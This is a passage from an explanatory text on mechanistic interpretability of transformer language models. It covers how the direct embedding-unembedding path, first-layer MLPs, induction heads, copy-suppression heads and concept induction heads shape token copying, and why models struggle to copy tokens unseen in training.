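The bigram subnetwork also changes over training. In Pythia-1B, it was most compact around step 4,000 of 143,000, when Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949. By the end of training, 500,000 weights could reach only 0.919. The full model most closely resembled a bigram model more than 2,000 steps before the subnetwork was most compact. One explanation they offer is that training later reuses some of the same weights for predictions that depend on more context.

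### The first MLP as part of the embedding

If the first MLP rewrites the current token before most other components read it, W_E may be the wrong place to look for the token's representation. *Copy Suppression* therefore defines an effective embedding for GPT-2 Small:

effective embedding of a = MLP_0(W_E x_a)

MLP_0 is the first MLP, because the study counts layers from zero. The definition leaves out the attention layer before it, so the result depends only on the input token. The study used this vector to get the 84.70% figure given earlier for one attention head.

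Earlier research on GPT-2 Small found that when a circuit uses the identity of an input token, the output of the first MLP often matters more than the embedding. Weight tying is a plausible reason. In a tied model, keeping the embedding of "ha" in the residual stream makes the model more likely to predict "ha" again. The first MLP can write the token's identity in a different direction, so that later layers can read it without the token's own score going up.

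*Copy Suppression* provides the most direct evidence. It reports running GPT-2 Small normally through the first MLP and then subtracting the embedding, W_E x, from the residual stream. The average loss fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, over the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 documents (about three million tokens). After the first layer, then, the model needs almost nothing from the raw embedding that the first layer's output doesn't already provide.

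This test measures more than the direct path, because subtracting the embedding so early removes W_U W_E x from the logits and also changes the input to the 11 remaining layers. These two effects could partly cancel. For instance, the direct path might improve some predictions while the raw embedding slightly disturbs the later layers. The result limits only the combined effect on average loss, so the direct path alone could raise or lower the loss by more than 0.003.

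Other models also depend heavily on their first layer. In Pythia-6.9B, Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers in turn, passing the residual stream through unchanged. Skipping the first layer did serious damage, while skipping any other barely raised perplexity. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so tying alone can't explain the need to rewrite the embedding. The experiment removed each layer's attention and MLP together, so it doesn't show which one matters. In an informal online exchange about GPT-2, one contributor reported that deleting the first MLP ruins performance while deleting any other MLP doesn't, and that the first attention layer seems to matter little.

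The effective embedding is still only an approximation. *Copy Suppression* examined an attention head in GPT-2 Small's eleventh layer at places where it was especially useful. The head's attention to the most important earlier tokens averaged 0.21. When the researchers kept only the part of the head's input that lay along those tokens' effective embeddings, attention fell by a median of 0.09. When they instead used the residual stream from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and the start-of-text token, the median fall was 0.06. The layers in between evidently add to a token's representation, even without information from its neighbours.

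### Components that erase the embedding

The embedding could fade simply because the layers add other vectors to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested that training also shapes some components to delete information and free up room. The stream has few dimensions for everything that layers write to it. By layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the MLP neurons that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

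An attention head can delete information by attending to the current position. Suppose that it gives that position a weight of A, and that v is an eigenvector of its matrix W_OV with eigenvalue λ. If the stream contains v, the head adds Aλv, which leaves

v + Aλv = (1 + Aλ) v

With A = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.5 halves this part of the stream, −1 removes it, and −2 reverses it. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues.

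A neuron can do the same. It reads the stream along a direction k and, if the reading is positive, adds its output vector multiplied by that reading. If k has length 1 and the output vector is −ck, the stream's component along k shrinks to 1 − c times its original size. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues call these observations hints, and add that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

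Later studies found more evidence of deletion. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with opposed input and output weights activate very often. It also cites work by Dao and colleagues on a small language model, where several attention heads remove what a first-layer head wrote, so the deleted information in that case did not come from the direct path.

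Opposed weights may also correct a prediction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls neurons that write against what they read "depletion" neurons. One of them lowers the score of "again" when the stream contains signals both for and against predicting it. In the study's examples, "again" was already a weak candidate for the next word. Such a neuron may reduce a mistaken guess even when the current token is a different one, so its weights alone can't show that it erases the current token's embedding.

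Voita and colleagues searched for neurons that detect the current token in the first half of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These token detectors respond to between one and five particular tokens regardless of context. To qualify, a neuron had to respond at least 95% of the time when any of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

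They then multiplied each detector's output vector by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes and suppresses. One "weather" detector in the largest model promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". More than 80% of token detectors suppress the tokens that activate them, although those tokens are not always the most suppressed. These detectors therefore lower the current token's score directly, in addition to promoting tokens that compete with it.

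In these models, lowering a token's score also erases its embedding, because OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In the untied OLMo and Pythia models described earlier, a neuron can lower a token's score while leaving its embedding intact, because the token's embedding and output vector are nearly perpendicular. Multiplying a neuron's output by the unembedding would show suppression whether or not the embedding is erased.

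The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, which together respond to just over 10,000 tokens, only about a fifth of the vocabulary. Other neurons may also suppress the current token, and the study doesn't measure the total effect. The 80% figure is based on the signs of weights, so it doesn't measure how far the token's score falls in actual text, and the experiment didn't switch the detectors off.

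Larger OPT models have more token detectors, which might help explain why the logit lens still shows the input token in most layers of the smallest model. But the two studies used different measurements. A fair test would apply the logit lens to the whole OPT family, with and without the detectors.

Some attention heads lower the scores of copied tokens. *Copy Suppression* suggests, as an untested theory, that in tied models these heads might have formed to offset the large diagonal of W_U W_E. The strongest such heads in the study were in tied models, and the tokens they suppress least include function words such as "of" and "the", whose short output vectors give them small self-logits. However, similar heads also appear in untied models, which lack the large diagonal, so the theory doesn't explain them there. *Copy Suppression* proposes checking whether tokens attend to themselves in these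 heads early in training.

### Removing only the direct path

In larger models, direct copying is clearly visible in the raw embeddings of GPT-2 and in the middle layers of BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M. Reading the signal at either point leaves out layers that would normally contribute, so it doesn't show how much the direct path favours a repeat in the model's final prediction. Measuring this requires running every layer normally and removing the direct path at the end.

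*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) applied this kind of subtraction to another component, the first MLP, in small two-layer transformers that sort sequences. One test subtracted the MLP's output from the stream just before the final normalisation, so the second layer could still read it. This made the result worse in some of the models, so their final predictions depended on the first MLP's output directly as well as through the second layer.

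The closest published tests on language models measure slightly different things. Chang and Bergen's run with embeddings alone measures what the direct path can do without any layers. Elhage and colleagues did much the same in a two-layer attention-only model. They fixed the attention patterns, set the heads' outputs to zero and recorded the loss of the direct path alone. The deletion in *Copy Suppression* removes the direct path from a working model, but it also removes the embedding from the later layers' input.

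There seems to be no published experiment that removes only W_U W_E, or only its diagonal, from a large trained language model. To remove just the diagonal, one would run the model as usual, keep the scale σ of its final normalisation fixed, and subtract from the current token's logit

u_a · (e_a − ē) / σ

where u_a is the token's output vector, with any learned gain folded in, and ē is the average embedding. Subtracting the average first keeps whatever all embeddings share, such as the large offset in GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues similarly replace a direction with its mean in their own experiments, because setting it to zero can push a model into states it never meets in normal use and make the removed part look more important than it is.

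The average loss would be a poor measure of the result. Suppose that the direct path adds 2 to the current token's logit and that the full model gives a repeat a probability of 1%. Removing the direct path's contribution would lower that probability to about 0.14%, which would raise the loss by 1.99 nats wherever the token does repeat and lower it by 0.009 nats everywhere else. If one token in 230 were a repeat, these changes would almost cancel in the average, even though the direct path had made each repeat seven times as likely. Experimenters would therefore have to report the loss separately for positions with and without a repeat.

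## How do transformers copy a token from earlier in the text?

A transformer needs an attention head to copy a token from earlier in the text, because only attention moves information between positions. A copying head uses the embedding and unembedding matrices of the direct path, with one more matrix between them. It also has a rule for choosing which position to read.

### One more matrix in the chain

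In the path expansion, the direct path adds W_U W_E x_n to the scores at position n, and a head that gives position k the weight A(n, k) adds

A(n, k) · W_U W_OV W_E x_k

If W_OV were the identity matrix, the head would add the scores that the direct path gives when token k is the current token, scaled by the attention weight. In a tied model, such a head would tend to copy, because every raw self-logit is positive. In an untied model like Pythia-2.8B, a token's embedding is nearly perpendicular to its output vector, so W_OV also has to turn the embedding towards the output vector.

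A real W_OV can't be the identity, because each head works in only a few dimensions, often 64 or 128, but that is still enough for copying. The earlier estimate for random directions, √(2 ln V / d), gives 0.58 for 64 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257. The head would raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong token a little over half as much as that of the token it copies, and the scores of most other tokens far less.

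A second table sets the attention weights. Up to a constant scale, position n gives position k the attention score

x_n^T · W_E^T W_QK W_E · x_k

and a softmax over all positions up to n turns these scores into weights. Elhage and colleagues call W_E^T W_QK W_E the QK circuit. It has one entry for every pair of tokens, which sets how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one.

With these two tables, a single head can solve the password problem, which a zero-layer model cannot. If "swordfish" has an attention score 4 higher than each of ten other positions at the final colon, it gets an attention weight of 0.85. If the head's OV circuit has an entry of 12 from "swordfish" to itself, the head then adds about 10.1 to the logit of "swordfish". Its odds against a token whose logit the head doesn't change rise by a factor of about 25,000. The same head can do this for "marigold" in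 the other prompt.

### Copying heads in one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer attention-only models devote a very large share of their capacity to copying. Ten of the 12 heads were clearly copying by the eigenvalue statistic. The diagonal entries of the OV circuits were also mostly positive, and inspecting the largest entries gave the same impression. Tokens also raised the scores of similar tokens, though less than their own.

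The QK circuits use something like bigram statistics to restrict this copying to plausible next tokens. The direct path stores such statistics as scores for the next token, whereas a copying head uses them to select which earlier token to attend to.

Some heads can copy a word even when the tokeniser splits its later occurrence. Tokenisers usually include the space before a word in its token, so " Ralph" may be one token while "Ralph" after an opening quotation mark becomes "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

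Each head implements rules about three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and the next one. These rules are called skip-trigrams because any number of tokens may stand between the earlier token and the current one. But a head can't set each rule separately. The current token affects only how much attention the earlier token gets, and the earlier token alone determines which next-token scores go up.

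As a result, a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raises the scores of the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The table below shows an invented example in which "in" attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5 and "at" attends to it with a weight of 0.4. The OV entries from "keep" are 6 for "mind" and 5 for "bay".

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
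|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| keep … at | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |

After "at", the head boosts "mind" more than "bay". The product of the two correct boosts always equals the product of the two wrong ones (here 3.0 × 2.0 = 2.5 × 2.4), so the head can't produce the correct boosts without the wrong ones.

Two heads could avoid the fault if one attended from "in" and made "mind" more likely, while the other attended from "at" and made "bay" more likely. The direct path could also make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came before. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights, but did not measure how much they add to the loss. They consider the errors worth accepting for the sake of the correct predictions.

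### Building an induction head

An attention head in a one-layer transformer of the usual design can't look up what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The head's attention score for an earlier position depends on the token there and perhaps on the position itself, but not on the token before it. If a text contains A B and later reaches A again, the head attends to B only if it learned in training that B plausibly follows A.

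An induction head overcomes this with help from a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", has appeared once, and the text has now reached another "w".

The helper is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it. When the model processed the first "ax", this head wrote a transformed copy of "w" into the residual stream at that position. The stream there now holds both "ax" and a record that "w" came before it, in different directions.

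The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the second "w" and compares it with these records. If W_prev is the previous-token head's W_OV matrix, and that head puts all its attention on the preceding position, the relevant part of the induction head's attention score is

x_n^T · W_E^T W_QK W_prev W_E · x_{k−1}

In this formula, the head's score for position k depends on the token at k − 1. The product of the four matrices is another table over pairs of tokens. When its diagonal is large, the score for position k is high wherever the token at k − 1 is the same as the current token. The head therefore attends to "ax", the token after the earlier "w".

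The last step is ordinary copying. The induction head's OV circuit raises the score of the token it attends to, so "ax" becomes more likely. Once "ax" is the current token, the same procedure makes "wing" more likely.

The match has to be stronger in a longer text. If the matching position has a score 8 higher than every other position, it gets 98% of the attention among 50 positions but 86% among 500. If "w" has appeared twice, followed by a different token each time, the head splits its attention between those two tokens. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

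Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for when one head's attention depends on an earlier head's output, because that output changes the "keys" that the later head's queries are compared with. In the usual design, this requires two attention layers. The smeared keys of the letter experiment provide the previous token within a single layer, which could let that model find matches in much the same way. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the induction heads had almost entirely positive eigenvalues in both the table that matches tokens and the table that copies them.

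The first account of this model was too simple. A software bug had affected the diagram of which heads read from which, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. These two induction heads may therefore compare more than one preceding token, which would help when the current token has been followed by different tokens earlier in the text.

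### Repeated random tokens

In ordinary text, a model can copy a token correctly without using induction. After "Barack", the direct path can predict "Obama" without using earlier text, and a simple copying head can find an earlier "Obama" because that token plausibly follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues therefore drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the whole sequence three times. The induction heads attended as the theory predicted, although the training data contained nothing like these sequences.

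Bigram knowledge doesn't help on such text, so a model that sees only the current token can do no better than guess, as in the password example. With V = 50,257 equally likely tokens, it gives the correct token an average probability of 1/V, or 0.002%, and its average loss is at least 10.8 nats. If a model does better on the second pass through the sequence, the direct path can't explain the improvement.

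However, a model can give the correct token a probability above 1/V without induction. If it ignored the order of tokens in a block of 25 and raised all their probabilities equally, it would give the correct one a probability of up to 4%. A head's attention pattern shows whether it uses the order.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior, as any head that raises the probability of B after A B … A on repeated random sequences. Researchers can therefore identify such heads in large models, where MLP layers make the weights much harder to read.

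Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by how far the loss at the 500th token fell below the loss at the 50th. They suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most of this ability, including in looser tasks such as translation. They rate the evidence as strong for small attention-only models but only correlational for large ones.

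### Comparing paths by length

Elhage and colleagues also compared the direct path with the attention heads in a two-layer model. They grouped the terms of the expanded model by how many heads a token's information passes through before it reaches the scores. The direct path contains no heads, a single-head term contains one, and the longest paths contain two, one in each layer.

The method runs the model several times on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and all later runs reuse them. In the second run, the heads calculate their outputs but add nothing to the residual stream, so the loss is that of the direct path alone. In the third run, each head adds its saved output from the second run, which it calculated from the embeddings alone. This brings in every path through a single head, but not paths through two or more. The changes in loss from one run to the next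 give the marginal effect of each group of paths.

The two-head paths had little effect. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model's behaviour comes mainly from the direct path and the single-head terms. They also concluded that, among the single heads, those in the second layer, which include the induction heads, deserve the most attention.

The first layer still matters despite this result. The recorded attention patterns already reflect the effect of the previous-token head, so the method attributes matches to the induction heads that they could not have found alone. Removing the previous-token head from a normal run would disrupt those matches.

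The credit also depends on the order of the runs. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the direct path and a head each add 2 to the correct token's logit. The loss is 0.69 nats with neither, 0.13 with one and 0.02 with both. Whichever is added first gets a credit of 0.57 nats and the other gets 0.11, although they contribute equally. This method always adds the direct path first, so it favours the direct path when the heads support the same token. It can also undervalue the direct path, which was trained together with the heads and may make errors alone that they would correct.

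The comparison also doesn't isolate copying, because it uses the average loss over all text. The direct path lowers that loss mostly by using the current token to predict a different token that often follows it.

### Training without repeated pairs

Another way to find out what induction heads contribute is to train a model without rewarding them. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out position j if the token pair (x_{j−1}, x_j) has already appeared in the same context.

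The HAPAX training rule leaves a token out of the loss if an induction head could predict it by copying from earlier in the text. If "the cat" appears twice, the second "cat" is left out. The second "the" still counts toward the loss unless the word before it is also the same both times, because an induction head needs a matching token to start from. Two models with a billion parameters each were trained on 40 billion tokens from the same dataset, one with the usual loss and one with HAPAX. The rule removed 12.7 billion tokens, or 31.7%, from the HAPAX model's loss.

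They then gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and tested whether it predicted the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A stricter version, which also removed pairs of tokens with similar embeddings such as "National" and " National", lowered accuracy by 89%.

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also rewards avoiding it. At every position that counts toward the loss, the next token has never followed the current token earlier in the text, so a model can lower its loss by learning to avoid tokens that have. This would explain why the HAPAX model became worse at repeating passages from Wikipedia as training continued, and why six of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token after an earlier match lowered the probability of the correct token. The 66% fall therefore probably combines weaker copying with learned avoidance.

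The attention pattern was harder to suppress. In the ordinary model, the ten strongest heads gave the matching position an average of 61% of their attention, compared with 40% in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues suspected that previous-token heads form for other reasons and that later heads pick up their signal easily. To test this, they copied the output of one early layer from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The highest matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The match was still weak, but the three highest-scoring heads were also among the top five in the fully trained model.

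Tasks that require taking the answer from the prompt suffered. The HAPAX model did worse on 23 of the 24 such tasks with a clear difference. Tasks that require a new answer mostly survived. In these, the model sees five examples, such as countries with their capitals, and has to complete a sixth. The HAPAX model was better on 13 of the 21 tasks with a clear difference, but the results varied widely:

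| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| Topic of a news item | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Musician to instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

The large losses are in tasks with few possible answers. In these tasks the correct answer, such as "positive" or "negative", has usually appeared among the examples already, so a model can score well by copying an answer from them. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one, the HAPAX model did better on 24 of 25 tasks. This counts against the idea that a model must learn to copy before it can learn from examples, at least at this size.

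The figure of 31.7% is better read as an upper limit on how much of ordinary text copying can predict, though it has been read as an estimate. Once "of the" has appeared in a text, the rule removes the "the" from every later "of the", even though a bigram table predicts that word quite well on its own. An induction head at "of" may also find several words that followed "of" earlier and favour the wrong one.

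HAPAX also changes what the direct path learns about immediate repetition. Suppose a text has ten "ha" tokens in a row, followed by "!". In ordinary training, another "ha" follows in nine cases out of ten. Under HAPAX, only the first repeat and the final "!" count, because the pair "ha ha" is no longer new after it first appears. The observed rate therefore falls from 90% to 50%. This would tend to lower the self-logit of "ha", even though Şahin and colleagues designed the rule to suppress copying from context. They did not examine the direct path.

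### Copying tokens and copying words

Large models also copy in units longer than a token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of copying heads in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Token induction heads copy the next token, as described above. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts that repeated a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, and ended the second copy just after the word's first token. They also ran a corrupted version with unrelated tokens in the first half, so that there was nothing to copy. Then they took one head's output at the last random token before the word in the intact prompt and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted run.

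When a model is about to copy a word made of several tokens, a head that copies single tokens should make only the word's first token more likely. But some heads also raised the probability of the second token one step later, which suggests that they carry information about the whole word. This effect was at most a third as large for sequences of random tokens, so these heads seem to copy meaningful units and not just several tokens at once.

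The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window". The concept heads attended to "ane", the last token, where earlier research had found that models tend to collect a word's meaning. Few heads ranked high on both measures, although some attended to both places.

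Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-ranking heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. The model had to continue a second list of ten words that matched a first list.

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translating, or giving synonyms or antonyms | largely unaffected | much worse |

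A model can still copy English words after losing either route because it can use the other. The results were similar in three of the four models, but the effect of removing the token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

With its token heads disabled, a model may paraphrase text it was asked to copy. Llama-2-7b could copy a sentence from Nabokov exactly, but with 32 token heads disabled, it kept the meaning and rearranged the sentence, so that "in many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a one-line expression that produces the same list.

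### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads reduce copying. The simplest copying rules often favor a word that has appeared but doesn't fit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, they can favor "love" when the next word should be "war". *Copy Suppression* explains how a head in GPT-2 Small's eleventh layer makes such guesses less likely.

Suppression begins when earlier layers raise the score of "love" at the position of "and". The head detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends to the earlier "love". Its OV circuit then lowers the score of the attended token, whereas a copying head would raise it. Similarly, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model initially predicts "Adobe", and the head lowers that score in favour of "passwords".

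An induction head's query is based on the current token, but this head's query is based on the token that the model is about to predict. To check this, the researchers used each token's output vector as the query and compared it with the effective embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. Tokens matched themselves much less well when the researchers used effective embeddings for both the query and the vectors compared with it. This suggests that the head isn't simply matching similar vectors, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2's input and output embeddings are tied.

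They also measured how much of the head's behaviour this account covers. They disabled everything the head does except lowering the scores of earlier tokens that the model currently predicts, and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model. If D is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, the share explained is

1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head disabled)

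Over ordinary web text, restricting both what the head writes and which positions it reads preserved 76.9% of its direct effect on the output. Restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only which positions it reads preserved 95.2%. These figures cover a single head, so they don't measure how much copying GPT-2 Small suppresses in total. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head acts, or how strongly.

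Because of copy suppression, ablating a copying head can make it look less important than it is during normal use. When researchers remove the head that copies "love", the suppression head no longer has anything to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. The study measured this effect on sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere together and Mary then gives something to the other person, so the next word should be "John". When the researchers disabled the three heads that copy "John" to the output, later heads partly compensated. Two suppression heads supplied 39% of the compensation, and the rest came from heads that took over some of the copying and from other changes.

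### What remains for the direct path

The direct path can't carry information about earlier tokens, because W_U W_E x_n depends only on the current token. Consistent with this, when Feucht and colleagues disabled the token heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy random tokens, even though W_U W_E was intact.

The direct path can still influence which token the model copies. Suppose a text contains both "bank account" and "bank holiday" and then reaches "bank" again. An induction head might raise "account" and "holiday" equally. If the direct path has learned in training to give "account" a logit 1.5 higher, "account" becomes more than four times as likely as "holiday". Tests on random tokens remove this influence by design, so they can't measure how much it matters in ordinary text.

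They also hardly test immediate repetition. Only about one in 2,000 sequences of 25 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257 has two identical neighbours, so a model could get nearly the same result with high or low self-logits. The HAPAX rule affects self-logits, but the published tests of the trained models don't measure this effect.

Runs of a repeated token would not separate the two mechanisms either, because an induction head can also produce them. At the second "ha" of "ha ha", the preceding token is the same as the current one, so the head can attend to its own position and copy the "ha" there. Only the first repeat is informative, because after a single "ha" an induction head has no earlier case to follow, while the direct path favours another "ha" as strongly as it does later in the run, apart from the effects of normalisation and position vectors. An experiment could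 disable the induction heads and compare the first repeat with later ones. It would also need to subtract the direct path's own term, as described earlier, because MLP layers and heads that attend to the current token could still contribute to the first repeat.

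## Can a transformer copy a token it never saw in training?

A transformer trained in the usual way often can't output a token that was missing from its training text, even when the prompt contains that token. It can copy such a token if some path carries the token's embedding to the unembedding almost unchanged and the embeddings of different unseen tokens stay far enough apart to be told apart.

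### An unseen token in a zero-layer model

Suppose a zero-layer model's vocabulary includes the token "zorp", which never occurs in the training text. If the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, the embedding of "zorp" gets no gradient, because the model uses it only when "zorp" is the current token. It keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, a common training rule that makes every weight slightly smaller at each step. Training does change the output vector of "zorp", but nothing moves it towards the embedding. Training therefore doesn't make the model more likely to predict "zorp" after "zorp" than any other token.

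When the embedding and unembedding share one matrix, the direct path from "zorp" gives "zorp" itself a high logit without any training. In an untrained tied model the size of the smallest GPT-2, that logit would be about 15.4, and the other logits would be close to zero.

Training still changes the shared vector of "zorp", because it keeps lowering the token's score as a candidate for the next place. Without normalisation, and with a learning rate of η, a step of gradient descent changes the vector e_z to

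e_z − η Σ_i P(i) q(z|i) e_i

This moves "zorp" away from the tokens that do occur. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) notes that each push is proportional to the predicted probability of "zorp", so the push weakens as the model learns that "zorp" never comes next. Adam, the usual optimiser, partly offsets this weakening because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) attributes a wider crowding of the embeddings to the same push on rare tokens, and reports that freezing the rare tokens' vectors during training reduces the crowding.

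All unseen tokens get nearly the same push. The embedding of "zorp" is e_z = r_z − g, where r_z is its random starting vector and g is the total push. After "zorp", another unseen token scores about |g|², while "zorp" scores about |r_z|² + |g|², so "zorp" still leads by about |r_z|². The push lowers the score of "zorp" after familiar tokens, but it doesn't stop a tied zero-layer model from copying the token.

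Normalisation makes the push more harmful because it fixes the length of the stream, and g takes up part of that length. If g grows to three times the length of r_z, the vectors of two unseen tokens have a cosine of 0.9, and the lead of "zorp" over other unseen tokens falls from 15.4 to about 4.9. With that lead, "zorp" still has a 99% probability against one unseen rival, but only about 56% against a hundred.

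### Untrained tokens in real models

Real vocabularies contain tokens like "zorp", because developers often train the tokeniser and the model on different text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for such tokens in 24 open models. They used the embeddings to pick out the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then gave each model repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to appear again. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts.

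Some tokens fail this test in both designs. With a shared matrix, 67 of 999 candidate tokens failed in GPT-2 XL and 800 of 5,117 in Gemma 7B. With separate matrices, 14 of 993 failed in Pythia-6.7B and 178 of 993 in OLMo-7B. These counts mostly reflect how well each tokeniser fits the training data, so they can't show which design copies unseen tokens better. They do show that the whole model can fail to repeat a token even with a shared matrix.

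Land and Bartolo suggest that the scores are low because untrained output vectors share a direction, which lets a model keep a constant component in its residual stream that gives all the untrained tokens very negative logits. In a zero-layer model, the stream after "zorp" contains only the embedding of "zorp", so no constant component lowers its score. In a deeper model, the layers can add the component after any token, including "zorp".

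### Two theorems about copying

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest copying task, in which the input is one symbol and the correct output is the same symbol. The model trains on examples such as A → A, B → B and C → C, and is then tested on whether it answers D, a symbol it never saw in training, with D.

Transformers can learn to compare symbols they have never seen, but producing those symbols is harder. The same work proves that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer, trained on enough different symbols, can learn to output one number for pairs like AA and another for pairs like AB, and apply the rule to new symbols. Copying instead requires the model to give the highest score to a token that was never a correct answer in training.

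The theorems on copying concern a model with one attention layer of several heads, tied embeddings and no MLP. There is no residual path around the attention, so the unembedding receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, and the model has no direct path. With a single input token, each head has to give that token all its attention. Leaving out the position vector, the model reduces to

logits = W_E^T M W_E x, where M = Σ_h W_OV^h

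The first theorem describes the start of training in the limit where the width, the size of each head and the number of heads all grow without bound. For any learning rates that make the training loss fall at a bounded rate at that point, the loss on the unseen symbol does not fall.

For the second theorem, Boix-Adserà and colleagues replace each W_OV^h with W_OV^h + b_h I, where I is the identity matrix and b_h is a single trainable number that starts at zero. With suitable learning rates, the loss on the unseen symbol now falls from the start, at a rate that does not shrink to zero as the width grows.

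### Why one number makes the difference

In the first model, training on A → A adds to M something close to a multiple of e_A e_A^T, where e_A is the embedding of A. This matrix takes the part of its input that lies along e_A and returns it along e_A. Its effect on the self-logit of D is

e_D^T (e_A e_A^T) e_D = (e_A · e_D)²

The embeddings start as random vectors with a length of about 1, so this square is typically about 1/d, compared with 1 for A itself. In the limit of large width d, learning to copy A therefore doesn't help the model copy D. Training also changes the embeddings, but in the same limit the changes to A's embedding don't help with D either.

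The number b works differently because all symbols share it. It adds b|e_A|² to the self-logit of A, so every training example pushes b up. That also raises the self-logit of D, which includes b|e_D|². With 100 symbols at right angles to one another, a total b of 10 gives D a probability of 99.6%.

For a single input token, the added term is b · W_E^T W_E x, which is the direct path of a tied model with an adjustable scale. An ordinary residual path would supply the same term with b fixed at 1. In the example with 100 symbols, D's probability would then start at 2.7% instead of 1%, but it would rise during training only if something else in the model, such as the learned gain of a final normalisation, increased the scale. The two also differ in longer texts, where a residual path carries only the current token's embedding, while b lets a head carry the embedding of any token it attends to.

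The proof of the first theorem covers only the first instant of training, so we can infer little from it about what happens later. It also lets the width grow while the number of symbols stays fixed, whereas language models usually have many more symbols than dimensions. Suppose training adds e_i e_i^T to M for each of n symbols. The total effect is then about n/d on an unseen symbol and about 1 + (n − 1)/d on a training symbol. With 100 symbols and a width of 10,000, these are 0.01 and 1.01, so the model copies only symbols it has seen. With 50,000 symbols and a width of 768, they are about 65 and 66. When symbols greatly outnumber dimensions, the sum of all the e_i e_i^T is close to a multiple of the identity, so M has much the same effect as b. This rough calculation assumes random embeddings and equal training on copying each symbol, and training on ordinary text provides neither.

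Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained standard two-layer transformers with 16 heads per layer on the copying task, and found that the loss on unseen symbols got worse as the embedding dimension grew. They trained each model for 1,000 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on a separate set of unseen symbols, which should have favoured generalisation. Standard transformers have residual paths, so the lack of one in the proof is probably not the only reason for the failure. Models with b added to each head solved the task.

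They also trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text, adding b and a similar number in the matrix that sets each head's attention. These 288 extra parameters, in a model with 117 million, lowered perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Because they added both kinds of number at the same time, we can't tell how much of the gain came from easier copying.

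A second construction shows that the identity matrix also works when the token to be copied is earlier in the text. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, consider texts in which a trigger word is followed by an answer word and appears again at the end. The model then has to give the same answer word. Each input vector contains the current token and, in separate directions, the token before it, so a single attention layer can find the word that followed the trigger.

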